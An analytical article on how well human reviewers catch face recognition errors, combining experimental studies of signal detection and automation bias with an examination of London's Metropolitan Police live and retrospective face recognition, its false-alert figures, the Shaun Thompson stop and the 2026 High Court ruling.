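The researchers ran about nine million comparisons of passport-style photographs through four commercial algorithms. For each algorithm, they set four thresholds, at which it would wrongly match one in 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million pairs of strangers. From each of the three bands between these thresholds, they showed the volunteers the three pairs of different people with the highest similarity scores.

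Each volunteer judged 12 pairs from one algorithm, nine false matches and three true ones, on a seven-point scale from "absolutely certain" that the people were different to "absolutely certain" that they were the same. The researchers counted "not sure" as a rejection. The volunteers had no time limit, but most finished within ten minutes, or less than a minute per pair.

| Band (rate of false matches among strangers) | False matches in the band per 10 million comparisons | Share that reviewers wrongly accepted | Sensitivity (d′) |
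|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 9,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 |
| Middle: 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 900 | about 10% | 1.70 |
| Strictest: 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 90 | 21% | 1.24 |

The counts in the second column follow from the band definitions. The middle figure in the third column follows from the published d′ and criterion, which the next part explains.

A stricter threshold produces far fewer false matches, although those that remain are the closest lookalikes. At a threshold that allows 1 false match in 1,000 comparisons of strangers, ten million comparisons produce 10,000 false matches, and reviewers with these miss rates would wrongly accept roughly 900 of them. At 1 in 100,000, the same comparisons produce 100 false matches, and reviewers would wrongly accept roughly 20.

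Edakoth and colleagues found that reviewers caught 91.5% of the false matches in the loosest band and 79% in the strictest, so the miss rate more than doubled. In their discussion, they incorrectly write that detection rates fell by more than half.

The volunteers also recognised only 67% of the true matches. These were the lowest-scoring true matches that each algorithm had accepted, so they were harder than average. The ratio of nine false pairs to three true ones may also have pushed people towards answering "different".

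### Sensitivity and the response criterion

The miss rate alone is a poor measure of skill, because a reviewer who rejects every match never accepts a false one. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separately measures how well people distinguish two kinds of case and how readily they give one answer.

The theory assumes that every pair of faces gives the reviewer an impression of similarity. True matches give stronger impressions than false ones on average, but the two ranges overlap. *Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, the reviewer cannot tell true matches from false ones. The *response criterion*, c, describes how strong an impression has to be before the reviewer answers "same". A c of zero is neutral, and a positive c means the reviewer leans towards "different".

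If H is the share of true matches accepted, F is the share of false ones accepted, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

For the loosest band, z(67%) is 0.44 and z(8.5%) is −1.37, so d′ is 1.81. For the strictest band, z(21%) is about −0.80 and d′ drops to 1.24.

Reviewers can adopt a stricter criterion without getting better at telling faces apart, but they will then reject more true matches. Suppose a supervisor told the reviewers in the strictest band to be more careful, and they then accepted only 8.5% of false matches. If their d′ stayed at 1.24, they would accept only about 45% of true matches.

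The criterion (c) also fell, from 0.46 in the loosest band to 0.18 in the strictest. Edakoth and colleagues interpret this as reviewers being less inclined to say "different" to the harder pairs. That is doubtful, because the pairs came in random order and reviewers didn't know which band a pair belonged to. The same true matches also served as the comparison for all three bands, which fixed the hit rate (H). With H fixed, c has to fall by half as much as d′, and it did. Only the share of false matches accepted changed.

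By the same odds calculation as in the invented example of a million faces, a reviewer's answer of "same" multiplies the odds of a true match by about 8 in the loosest band (67% divided by 8.5%) and by about 3 in the strictest.

### Some algorithms' mistakes are easier to spot

The four algorithms were about equally accurate by the usual measures, but people caught some algorithms' mistakes more easily than others'. In the strictest band, d′ ranged from 1.06 to 1.44 across the algorithms, and people accepted about 17% of the false matches from two of them, 24% from the third and 29% from the fourth. In the middle band, there was no significant difference between the algorithms.

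Edakoth and colleagues suggest that buyers should take this into account when they choose an algorithm. That is sensible, but this study is weak evidence for ranking products. Each algorithm contributed only three false matches to each band, so one unusually convincing pair could change its result a lot. About 200 people judged each set, so the differences would probably recur with the same pairs, but a police force couldn't use them to predict what would happen with the next hundred false matches from the same software.

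Conditions in police work are also harder in several ways. The study used sharp, evenly lit photographs taken from the front, and its database was small compared with those that police search. Three quarters of the pairs were false, while at a passport desk almost everybody is who they say they are.

It is unclear how much the rarity of mismatches affects people's ability to catch them. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* cites an earlier experiment in which people missed nearly half of the mismatched pairs when 10% of pairs were mismatched, compared with a quarter when half were. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, tested rates of 50%, 10% and 5% and found no significant change in accuracy, although people did lean towards answering "same" when mismatches were rare.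 Each condition had 40 pairs, so there were only four mismatches at the 10% rate and two at the 5% rate, and the study could easily have missed a real effect.

### What a verdict on the screen does

The 801 volunteers never saw the algorithm's verdict, so their errors reflect the difficulty of the faces and not automation bias.

Research on automation bias began in other fields. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer that usually flagged events that needed a response. Students with the computer responded to 59% of the events it failed to flag, while students without it responded to 97% of the same events. Many of those with the computer also followed wrong recommendations that the gauges contradicted. A person reviewing a face match can check it only against their own impression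 of the two faces, which is often weak.

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested how a label affects people's judgement of face pairs. They gave 376 volunteers a paper booklet of face pairs and analysed the answers of 343. One group saw the pairs alone. The others saw each pair with a label, "same person" or "different people", and the researchers told them that the label came from a computer or from another person. Each pair carried one label in half of the booklets and the opposite label in the other half, so the labels gave no information about whether the faces matched.

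| Label | Different people accepted as the same | Same person recognised | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

Accuracy was similar in all three conditions. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, had found a similar influence of labels and thought that the labels might draw attention away from the faces, which should lower d′. Howard and colleagues found no clear drop in d′, but they did find a shift in the criterion. People could tell matching faces from different ones about as well as before, but needed less evidence to agree with the label. The label had the same effect whether it came from a person or a computer, even though more volunteers said they distrusted other people's judgement (18%) than a computer's (8%).

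A "same" label raised false acceptances by six percentage points. In the 2026 study, moving from the loosest band to the strictest raised them by more than twelve, which suggests that a close resemblance can mislead people more than a label does, though the faces and volunteers differed. But people have little reason to trust labels that are right only half the time. According to Kokje and colleagues, people in a study by Fysh and Bindemann relied more on the labels, and made more mistakes when one was wrong, after a round in which every label was correct and they got feedback on their answers. Real systems are right most of the time, so the people who use them see mostly correct labels every day. Labels also influence people more when faces are harder to see, as *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* found with masked faces.

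Kokje and colleagues used the output of a real algorithm that was right about 93% of the time. In their first experiment, with 94 participants, accuracy was 19% higher when the advice was right than when it was wrong. In their third, with 75 participants, accuracy was 29% lower with wrong advice than with right advice. Whether people were told that the system was 95% accurate, told that it was 70% accurate, or told nothing about its accuracy made no significant difference to how they handled its mistakes. Some of the gap must come from the faces, since a real algorithm goes wrong on pairs that are also hard for people. Only 14 of the 192 pairs in the first experiment came with wrong advice.

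The time-pressure experiment by Hua and colleagues avoids that problem, because each participant answered both before and after seeing the system's answer. When people had only guessed, they switched to the system's answer on 33% of the pairs it got wrong and 30% of those it got right. When they had been "definitely" sure, they switched on 6.7% of each. Whether they switched depended on their own confidence and hardly seemed to depend on whether the system was right. On the pairs the system got wrong, everyone who switched had started with the right answer.

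### Deferring too little

The same experiments show people ignoring good advice. In the study by Hua and colleagues, participants knew that the system was right on 92.3% of pairs. They averaged 65.3% on their own and 78.9% after seeing its answers, so they would have done much better by copying it every time. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, the algorithm made no mistakes on the 160 pairs. The researchers told participants that it had been over 99.9% accurate in earlier tests, but none of them scored 100%.

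Whether this is a fault depends on the reviewer's job. A person who copied the system in the first of these experiments would have scored 92.3% and caught none of its errors. Overall accuracy gives a lost lead and a wrongly accused person the same weight, but a police force that employs reviewers to prevent wrongful arrests presumably considers the wrongful accusation worse. Still, if reviewers reject true matches about as readily as false ones, the force loses leads and innocent people are hardly any safer.

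Performance also varies widely between people. In the first experiment by Kokje and colleagues, the average participant did worse than the algorithm, but 30 of the 94 beat it when they worked without its help.

### Training, experience and specialists

Using reviewers who match faces for a living does not eliminate errors. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, tested Australian passport officers on live people holding photo cards, and the officers accepted 14% of the "fraudulent" photographs. They did no better than students on a second task, and neither length of service nor training predicted who did well.

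A year later, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on candidate lists, which are closer to what a detective sees, in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*. They used real passport photographs and commercial software that searched more than a million images for the eight closest faces. Half of the lists contained an older picture of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or say that the applicant was not there.

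| Group | Number tested | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who check such lists as part of their job | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Passport officers made about 60 such checks a day at work, but that practice had not helped, perhaps because they seldom found out when they were wrong. The examiners did far better, though they still got almost a third of the lists wrong. They picked fewer wrong faces, which matters most for an innocent person on the list, but overlooked the applicant about as often as everyone else.

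The study tested only seven examiners, and it doesn't establish whether training made them good or whether people who were already good became examiners. The agency had no formal selection test at the time. Individual passport staff scored between 20% and 85% correct, so White and colleagues suggest choosing reviewers by testing them. Their test took about forty minutes, which seems a short time to spend once per reviewer given how widely scores varied.

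The evidence for training is weaker. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (Curley, Breese and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 12 studies in which training ordinary reviewers brought no overall improvement. In half of the studies, the trained group did worse. Narrower instruction can help. Edakoth and colleagues cite research in which novices improved after being told to concentrate on particular facial features. Once completed, training takes no time away from reviewing individual alerts, which makes it attractive to an organisation with a queue, but many agencies have yet to train their staff. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) cites a US government audit that found that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it.

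Some police forces recruit "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional memory or eye for faces. According to *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement*, researchers have not agreed on how to identify them, and there is no definitive figure for how much better they are. Curley and colleagues describe a study in which only three of 30 police officers who had already passed a screening as super-recognisers did consistently better across three difficult tests.

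Specialists also need more time than a guard or a border officer has. Howard and colleagues note that forensic examiners may spend weeks or months on a comparison. An organisation can send escalated cases to specialists, but it then depends on its ordinary reviewers to notice which cases are doubtful.

### Judging before seeing the verdict

Another proposal is that reviewers should write down their own judgement before seeing the system's answer. All 129 participants in the experiment by Hua and colleagues did this, and many still abandoned correct answers. Writing down a judgement first therefore doesn't eliminate deference to the system. It might reduce it somewhat, but the experiment didn't test this because it had no comparison group that saw the system's answer straight away.

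The record is useful even if the reviewer later gives in, because a supervisor can use it to look at the cases where the reviewer and the machine disagreed. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper about software security, Ghanem (2026) points out that a checker who reads the machine's verdict first is no longer statistically independent of it. In face matching, the reviewer's first answer is the independent one. Hua and colleagues also cite research in which statistically combining separate human and machine judgements gave better results than either alone. This supports counting the first answer instead of letting the reviewer revise it.

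In these experiments, people under no time pressure usually answer within five or six seconds, so an extra answer adds little time to a check that takes minutes.

Hiding the software's result from the reviewer is difficult in practice. If the software sends only pairs that it has matched, the reviewer knows the result even when the word "match" is hidden. To make the reviewer's first judgement independent, the organisation has to mix in pairs that the software did not match, and reviewing those also takes time.

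### Hiding scores and criminal records

Stewart and Kukucka tested whether a similarity score misleads people choosing from a candidate list. Their 149 participants compared a picture of a robber with three candidates, none of them the robber. The researchers randomly assigned the candidates scores of 98, 90 and 84. People rated the candidate with the highest score as looking most like the robber (4.2 out of 7, against 3.2 for the lowest). But the scores had no effect on whom they accused. Among those who picked someone, about a third chose the candidate with each score.

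Criminal records had a clearer effect. In a second task, the researchers randomly described one candidate as someone who had committed similar crimes, one as a prisoner at the time of the crime and one as a former member of the Coast Guard. Of the people who picked someone, 51% picked the man with the similar crimes and about a quarter picked each of the others, even though the prisoner could not have committed the crime. The two tasks can't be compared directly, because all the faces in one were White and all those in the other were Black. Most participants also failed the attention check. Even so, the result gives police a reason to keep criminal histories out of the comparison of faces, which takes no extra time if the software can display the pictures alone.

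Hiding the scores has less support, and some evidence against it. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, one group saw the algorithm's similarity score and another saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups told true matches from false ones equally well. But those who saw only the verdict became more inclined to answer "match", and became just as confident about borderline pairs as about clear ones. Those who saw the score were more cautious when it was near the threshold. When Kokje and colleagues added a score to the verdict, performance improved by only about one percentage point, with no benefit on pairs where the advice was wrong.

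Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, copied the system that Italian police use, which returns 50 candidates with a similarity percentage for each. They divided 180 people into groups that saw the percentages, did not see them, or saw them with an instruction to ignore them. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between these groups, but it did differ by layout. When the target was not on the list, people picked an innocent face 28% of the time if they saw the candidates in a grid, and about 40% if they saw them one at a time or in a column of four. This conflicts with Stewart and Kukucka's recommendation, based on research with eyewitnesses, to show candidates one at a time. The Italian participants had five seconds to memorise the target before searching, but could also call it up beside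 any candidate, so their task was somewhere between an eyewitness's and a detective's.

### Planting known errors

The override rate, the share of alerts that reviewers reject, is a poor measure of how well review is working, though organisations sometimes use it as one. It depends on how many alerts were false to begin with. In the strictest band, the volunteers rejected 79% of false matches and 33% of true ones. If half of all alerts were false, reviewers with those rates would reject 56% of alerts, and most of those rejections would be right. If only 5% were false, the same reviewers would reject 35%, and almost nine in ten of the rejections would be mistakes. True matches in ordinary work are probably easier than the ones in that study, so reviewers should wrongly reject fewer of them, but it's impossible to tell how many from the override rate alone.

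Measuring the miss rate requires knowing the right answers. White and colleagues suggested inserting known matches into passport officers' daily lists. For police searches, Stewart and Kukucka propose adding similar faces of people who cannot be guilty, such as someone who died before the crime. A reviewer who picks one has certainly made a mistake. Planted cases have an established use in measurement, but neither study tested whether they make reviewers more careful.

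Planted false matches can overstate how well reviewers catch real ones if the planted faces are easier to tell apart. Ghanem suggests comparing how often a reviewer misses a system's own errors with how often the same reviewer misses errors from elsewhere. If a reviewer accepts 20% of the software's real false matches but only 10% of the planted ones, the ratio is 2, and the planted test shows only half the reviewer's real miss rate. This is likely to happen when people choose the test faces. Edakoth and colleagues compared their results with a standard face-matching test whose pairs human experts had selected. The d′, a measure of how well people tell matching faces from non-matching ones, was between 1.64 and 1.75 on that test, against 1.24 for the pairs in the study's strictest band. Planted errors should therefore be false matches produced by the software in use, at the threshold in use.

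Testing reviewers with planted false matches takes time, because a small test gives only a rough estimate of the miss rate. If a reviewer accepts 10 of 50 planted matches, the best estimate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%. If the reviewer accepts 40 of 200, the range narrows to between 15% and 26%. At six minutes per check, 50 cases take five hours and 200 take twenty. An organisation can spread the cases over months, or pool the results of several reviewers if it only needs the team's miss rate. It also has to withdraw each planted alert before anybody acts on it.

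### A second reviewer who doesn't know the first answer

When a second reviewer knows the first one's answer, their errors are less likely to be independent. Howard and colleagues found that a label from another person moved people's judgements as much as one from a computer. Curley and colleagues showed 195 participants short videos of people walking down a corridor, then asked whether a photograph showed the same person. Sometimes participants were first told what a supposed super-recogniser had decided. When the photograph did show the same person, hearing that it was a match made participants quicker, more confident and more accurate, regardless of how good they were with faces. Only one participant scored as highly as super-recognisers typically do, so the experiment doesn't establish whether super-recognisers are also influenced.

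These results support keeping the second reviewer blind to the first decision, but they do not measure how many more false matches a blind second reviewer would catch. That number may be lower than people hope, because people tend to find the same strangers alike and so may miss the same false matches. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, the average similarity ratings that separate groups gave the mismatched pairs correlated with each other at about 0.9, but with the algorithm's scores at 0.43 or less. The study had only 16 mismatched pairs. Any two reviewers would also agree less than the groups did, because averaging smooths out individual differences.

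A blind second review of every alert doubles the checking time. Sending only the accepted alerts to a second person takes less time, but a second reviewer who knows this rule also knows what the first one decided. Mixing in a few rejected alerts would fix this, and each would add six minutes of review.

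## Face recognition in British policing

Reviewers in most face-matching experiments have only two pictures to compare, but a police officer checking a face recognition alert on a London street can also see the person and ask for a name. In *live* use, cameras compare passers-by with a list of people the police are looking for, and officers decide within moments whether to stop someone. In *retrospective* use, investigators take a picture of an unknown suspect after a crime and search stored photographs for a match, as the detectives did in the American cases. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) releases fairly detailed figures on its live operations. British forces keep much poorer records of their retrospective searches, although they request more than 300,000 a year.

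### From watchlist to identity check

The Met first used live face recognition in 2016. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using it, according to POST, the UK Parliament's research office for science and technology. The Met's current policy took effect on 11 September 2024. Holgate and Farbey (2026) describe the policy in detail in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, their High Court ruling on whether it is lawful.

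An officer who wants to run an operation applies in writing to a more senior officer, who must find it proportionate and can approve it in three situations: at a crime or missing-person hotspot, to protect a major event or site, or when there is specific intelligence that a wanted person is likely to be at a particular place. A crime hotspot is an area about 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or its rate of increase, is in the top quarter for the local command area.

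Officers then compile a *watchlist* of the people they hope to find. It can include missing people and anyone wanted by the courts, suspected of serious crimes or under certain court orders. Officers draw it up less than 24 hours before the operation and delete it afterwards, according to Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion*. Across 130 operations between September 2024 and May 2025, the average watchlist had 15,537 entries. Most of the pictures come from police custody because CCTV images are not accurate enough, according to Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026).

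The software gives each passer-by a similarity score against each watchlist entry. If a score exceeds the threshold, the software raises an alert and shows officers the two images together. It blurs the faces of everyone else on the screen and immediately deletes their templates. The threshold was 0.6 from January 2020 until June 2024 and has been 0.64 since 25 July 2024.

An operator, usually in a van, watches the camera feed and supports "engagement officers" on the street, who review each alert. They judge whether the match is viable, allowing for anything about the person, the system or the surroundings that might have caused a mistake. Under the policy, an alert must not automatically lead to an approach, but there is a "general expectation" that officers will engage with the person once they have assessed the images.

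Under the policy, an alert alone is not sufficient grounds for arrest, search or detention. Officers should first make further enquiries, which in practice means asking who the person is, looking at identity documents and checking police records. If someone refuses to cooperate and an officer honestly believes the arrest cannot wait, the officer can arrest them first and check as soon as possible afterwards. Officers keep a log of the operation, and the Met deletes the footage within 31 days. A commander can suspend or end the operation at any time.

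The officers who review alerts don't have much of a queue. About 97 faces a minute passed the camera at the Westfield shopping centre in Shepherd's Bush one day in November 2024, and about nine a minute at Thornton Heath that September. At the Met's later average of one alert for about every 1,450 faces, Westfield would produce an alert every 15 minutes and Thornton Heath one every two and three-quarter hours. Officers have to decide quickly because the person is walking away, at perhaps 80 metres a minute.

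### Eight, ten or twelve false alerts

The Met's annual report counted ten false alerts in the 12 months to September 2025. Holgate and Farbey give twelve for 1 January to 10 October 2025, and none among the 453 alerts between 11 September and the end of 2024. All ten in the annual report therefore seem to date from 2025, and the other two probably came in the few weeks after the report's period ended.

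The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* instead gives eight as the total number of false identifications, four of which it says led to a police check. That total doesn't match the Met's own count. It may be a garbled version of the court's figures, in which officers engaged with the person in eight of the twelve cases and did not in the other four.

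The year covered by the annual report is the best for calculating error rates because the number of alerts is also available. The cameras scanned just over three million faces and raised 2,077 alerts, of which the Met counted 2,067 as correct, according to POST. Police made 962 arrests.

| Period | False alerts per face | False alerts as a share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 10 September 2024 | 1 in 33,435 | 2.1% |
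| September 2024 to September 2025 | about 1 in 300,000 | 0.5% (10 of 2,077) |

The Met prefers the error rate per face, which it gives as 0.0003%. That number is useful to someone deciding whether to walk past the cameras, but an officer looking at an alert needs the error rate per alert, about 1 in 208. Both rates are low here, but one can be low while the other is high. Rail police in London scanned more than 500,000 faces in a trial that cost £320,000 and produced one false match and no arrests directly from face recognition (Liang, 2026, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*). The trial's error rate per face was lower than the Met's, but that rate doesn't measure whether the alerts were useful.

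The Met's false alerts per face fell about ninefold between the two periods in the table, and the most obvious cause is the higher threshold. The later rate is imprecise because it is based on only ten false alerts, but even if the true average were 18 a year, the rate would still have fallen fivefold.

The higher threshold may have roughly halved the rate of correct alerts. In the earlier period, there was one false alert per 33,435 faces and 2.1% of alerts were false, which works out to one alert for roughly every 700 faces. A year later there was one for every 1,450. At the old rates, three million faces would have produced about 4,200 correct alerts and 90 false ones, but the actual figures were 2,067 and ten. If the threshold explains the whole difference, the Met gave up some 2,100 correct alerts to avoid 80 false ones. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the Met also changed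 its rules on watchlists and locations in September 2024, and the number of wanted people varies from crowd to crowd.

The Met said the racial imbalance among the ten false alerts was not statistically significant and noted that the sample was small. Whether it is significant depends on the racial mix of the people who walked past the cameras. If half of them were Black, eight or more of ten false alerts would involve Black people by chance about 5% of the time. If a quarter were Black, this would happen about once in 2,400 times. The imbalance could arise even if the software recognised Black faces as well as others. A false alert requires a similar-looking person on the watchlist, so a list with many Black men on it gives Black male passers-by more chances of a false match.

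More recent figures are less complete. In Croydon, south London, the Met mounted cameras on lampposts and buildings from October 2025 to March 2026. It scanned 470,000 faces in 24 operations and made 173 arrests, with one false alert, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. The Met had not released the full evaluation when Statewatch published *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*, and it told Statewatch that its next annual report would come out around October 2026. It had not published that report when the government announced plans for a new law in November. By then the Met claimed more than 3,000 arrests in two years, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*.

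### What the officers add

According to Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*, officers did not stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025, and spoke briefly to the other six. Officers' review of the pictures therefore prevented at most four encounters, and possibly fewer, since an officer can also lose sight of someone in a crowd.

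The volunteers tested by Edakoth and colleagues wrongly accepted about a fifth of the hardest false matches. The Met's officers approached people after false alerts at about three times that rate, but the two rates are not fairly comparable, because a volunteer who answers "same" to a false match has made a mistake, while an officer who approaches someone may just be unsure. The policy encourages officers to settle the doubt by asking. The Met says that no false alert has led to an arrest, so officers' questions seem to have settled the doubt correctly in all six cases.

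Most of the officers' decisions concern people whom the software has identified correctly. More than half of the 2,077 alerts did not lead to an arrest, and only ten of those were false. Big Brother Watch, a privacy group, objects in *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners* that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. Some are on the list because a court has restricted what they may do, and officers want to check that they are complying. Reuters watched officers in Victoria question a man briefly after an alert of this kind and let him go. More accurate software would not have prevented the stop, because the alert was correct.

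The count of correct alerts may also be too high. Officers can confirm an alert only by finding out who the person is. If they let someone go without speaking to them, the Met has to classify the alert from the pictures alone and could count a close lookalike as a correct match.

### Shaun Thompson at London Bridge

Shaun Thompson, a Black Londoner who volunteers with a group that tries to keep young people away from violence, walked past the Met's cameras near London Bridge station on 23 February 2024. The software matched him with his brother, which led police to Thompson. The brother was on the watchlist because a court had issued a warrant for his arrest for breaching bail. He was on bail for allegedly inflicting grievous bodily harm on Thompson.

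According to Holgate and Farbey, the officers doubted that Thompson was the man on the list. They questioned him anyway and made him prove his identity, and when he declined to give his fingerprints they threatened to arrest him. They ended the encounter after looking at information about his brother on the Police National Computer. Thompson also showed them a copy of his passport photograph on his phone. He told the court that the experience left him angry, distressed and afraid that it would happen again.

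The officers correctly suspected a false alert but did not end the stop, so Thompson had to resolve their doubt himself with a document he happened to be carrying. A stranger who only superficially resembled the wanted man might have satisfied them sooner. Thompson is the man's brother, and brothers are among the hardest false matches for both software and people to detect. The two also share a surname, so a bank card might not have helped much either.

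Thompson was stopped when the threshold was 0.6 and an earlier policy was in force. The judgment doesn't give his score, so it is impossible to say whether the current threshold would have prevented the alert. The current rule that an alert alone does not justify detention should help someone in his position, if officers follow it when they have doubts.

### What the High Court decided

Thompson brought a legal challenge to the old policy with Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, who had watched the stop. After the Met replaced the policy, they withdrew that part of the claim under an agreement that included a payment to Thompson, and challenged the new policy instead. The High Court therefore never ruled on whether the officers had treated him lawfully.

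Carlo and Thompson accepted that the police have the power to use live face recognition, but argued that the policy left officers too much discretion over where to use it. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, an interference with privacy must be "in accordance with the law", and similar wording protects free expression and assembly. The rules must be public, and clear enough that the officials who use a power do not decide its scope. In 2020 the Court of Appeal had ruled against South Wales Police on this ground in *Bridges*, because the force's documents did not make clear who could go on a watchlist or where officers could put the cameras.

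The claimants commissioned an analysis from Martin Utley, a professor of operational research. He estimated that hotspots and the routes into them covered 85% of the Met's territory, or 62% if he counted only roads and paths. The Met replied that hotspots made up 25% of London, and that the parts where it could physically put a camera made up only 7.6%. Holgate and Farbey declined to admit Utley's reports. In their view, how much of a city a policy covers does not determine whether it is lawful, because the legal question is whether rules constrain the choice of location.

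The claimants also argued that "operational experience", which officers may rely on when they designate a hotspot, was opaque and subjective. The judges read it as the force's collective knowledge of crime in an area, applied to the specific question of whether the area is in the top quarter, and thought this very different from one officer's hunch.

The claimants also complained that a man who commits crimes in south-west London could be on a watchlist in the north-east. The judges found that the policy ties some categories of people to the crimes common at the hotspot, while others, such as people wanted by the courts, can appear on any watchlist. The judges thought this acceptable because extra names on a list involve "no more or less intrusion" on the rights of innocent people who walk past.

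That last step is doubtful, because each name added to a watchlist raises the chance that someone who is not on it will be wrongly flagged. The judgment itself cites tests by the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, on the Met's software at a threshold of 0.6. The software wrongly flagged about 1 passer-by in 60,000 with 1,000 people on the watchlist, and about 1 in 6,000 when the watchlist had 10,000. At the Met's recent error rates, the extra risk to any one person is tiny, so correcting this step might not have changed the result of the case.

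The court dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. It found that the rules on why and where the police may use the cameras, and whom they may look for, constrain one another, and that the duty to assess proportionality constrains them all. It also declined to treat the technology as more intrusive than it was at the time of *Bridges*. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) identifies significant questions that the narrow challenge left unanswered. The claimants had not argued that the policy was disproportionate, and nobody asked the judges to assess how well officers review alerts.

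In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the commissioner, Mark Rowley, called the ruling confirmation that the force was using the technology "responsibly and with care", although the judges had said explicitly that they were not concerned with the technology's merits. The judges refused to admit Carlo's later evidence about how officers behave, including her account of an officer who tried to stop a passer-by for covering their face near the cameras. The officer called this "suspicious activity" but accepted that it was legal. If her account is accurate, the cameras can lead to stops without an alert, which counts of false alerts would not include.

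### Searching stored photographs after a crime

Retrospective searches are older and far more common than people might expect from the public argument about camera vans. Trained officers have been able to search the Police National Database (PND) by face since 2013. The PND holds custody photographs, and the search image may come from CCTV, a dashcam, a phone or social media. The software returns a list of candidates, which a trained operator checks. The operator sends any plausible match to the investigating officer, who reviews it again, according to the Home Office factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025).

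Officially, two people look at every match, but the investigator sees the same pictures as the operator and already knows the operator's answer. Looking for other evidence adds more than this second look. Police guidance treats a match as intelligence that officers should corroborate before they act, much like the American "investigative lead".

In November 2026 His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), which inspects police forces in England and Wales, reported that investigators did not always corroborate potential matches before taking action, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. Inspectors found a small number of cases in which officers' excessive reliance on the software "led to inappropriate investigative action", as quoted in LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial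 recognition searches, watchdog warns*. Experienced investigators generally understood the limits of a match, but less experienced ones often did not and were more likely to request a search.

The Home Office published a survey of Police National Database users at the same time. A face recognition match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but roughly a third of respondents were wrong or unsure about this. Nearly two thirds could not recall any training on face recognition in the past year. The 779 respondents were 13% of those eligible and may differ from the rest. It isn't clear in which direction, although people interested in a subject are usually more willing to answer questions about it. The survey covered people with access to the database, and investigators who only receive the results may know less, since most guidance and training is for operators.

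A wrong answer in a survey removes one reason for confidence that officers won't arrest someone on the strength of a match, though it doesn't show that any officer has done so. In its response to the inspection, Big Brother Watch cites two people who suffered from such mistakes: Alvi Choudhury, whom police held for nine hours, and a roofer from Harlesden in London who ended up in court.

The inspectors could not count such cases. Forces often lacked the information to judge how well they were using the searches, and generally couldn't show that the searches had improved their performance. Two forces made more than 25,000 requests each in the year to March 2026, while several made fewer than a thousand. In Scotland, about 98% of searches produced no potential match, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*. A low success rate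 makes the number of searches a poor measure of their usefulness. It is not a strong argument against searching, because an unsuccessful search harms nobody and may cost little.

Forces are supposed to audit 1% of their search records. LBC's summary of the returns accounts for all 43 forces in England and Wales:

| Result | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the correct number of records | 2 |
| Audited more than the required 1% | 10 |
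| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor without access to the database | 2 |
| Sent no return, or an incomplete one | 22 |

Only 12 forces could show that anyone had checked the minimum number of searches. An auditor who looks only at the search record may not learn whether the match was right, or whether the investigator found other evidence before an arrest.

In 2025 HMICFRS urged forces to "fully exploit" retrospective face recognition searches, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* notes that searches have reduced the need to circulate suspects' pictures through the media. This also benefits innocent people, because a public appeal invites thousands of strangers to suggest lookalikes, and nobody measures how often they are wrong.

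### The Police National Database threshold

The number of candidates an operator sees depends on two settings, the maximum number of faces the search returns and the minimum score a face must reach. In 2024 the NPL tested the database's algorithm, made by Cognitec, and found that at the minimum score then in use it would return more false matches for some demographic groups than for others. One test gave a false positive rate of 9.9% for Black women, according to the parliamentary research note reproduced by Russell Webster. At that rate, about ten in every 100 searches for Black women who are not in the database would return false candidates.

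Police leaders responded by raising the threshold, which reduced both the false matches and the successful ones. In November 2024, the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, told chief constables about the change. Later that month, it lowered the threshold after forces complained about the effect on their work. Big Brother Watch (2026) cites a report by the journalism organisation Liberty Investigates that forces had lobbied to use biased face recognition.

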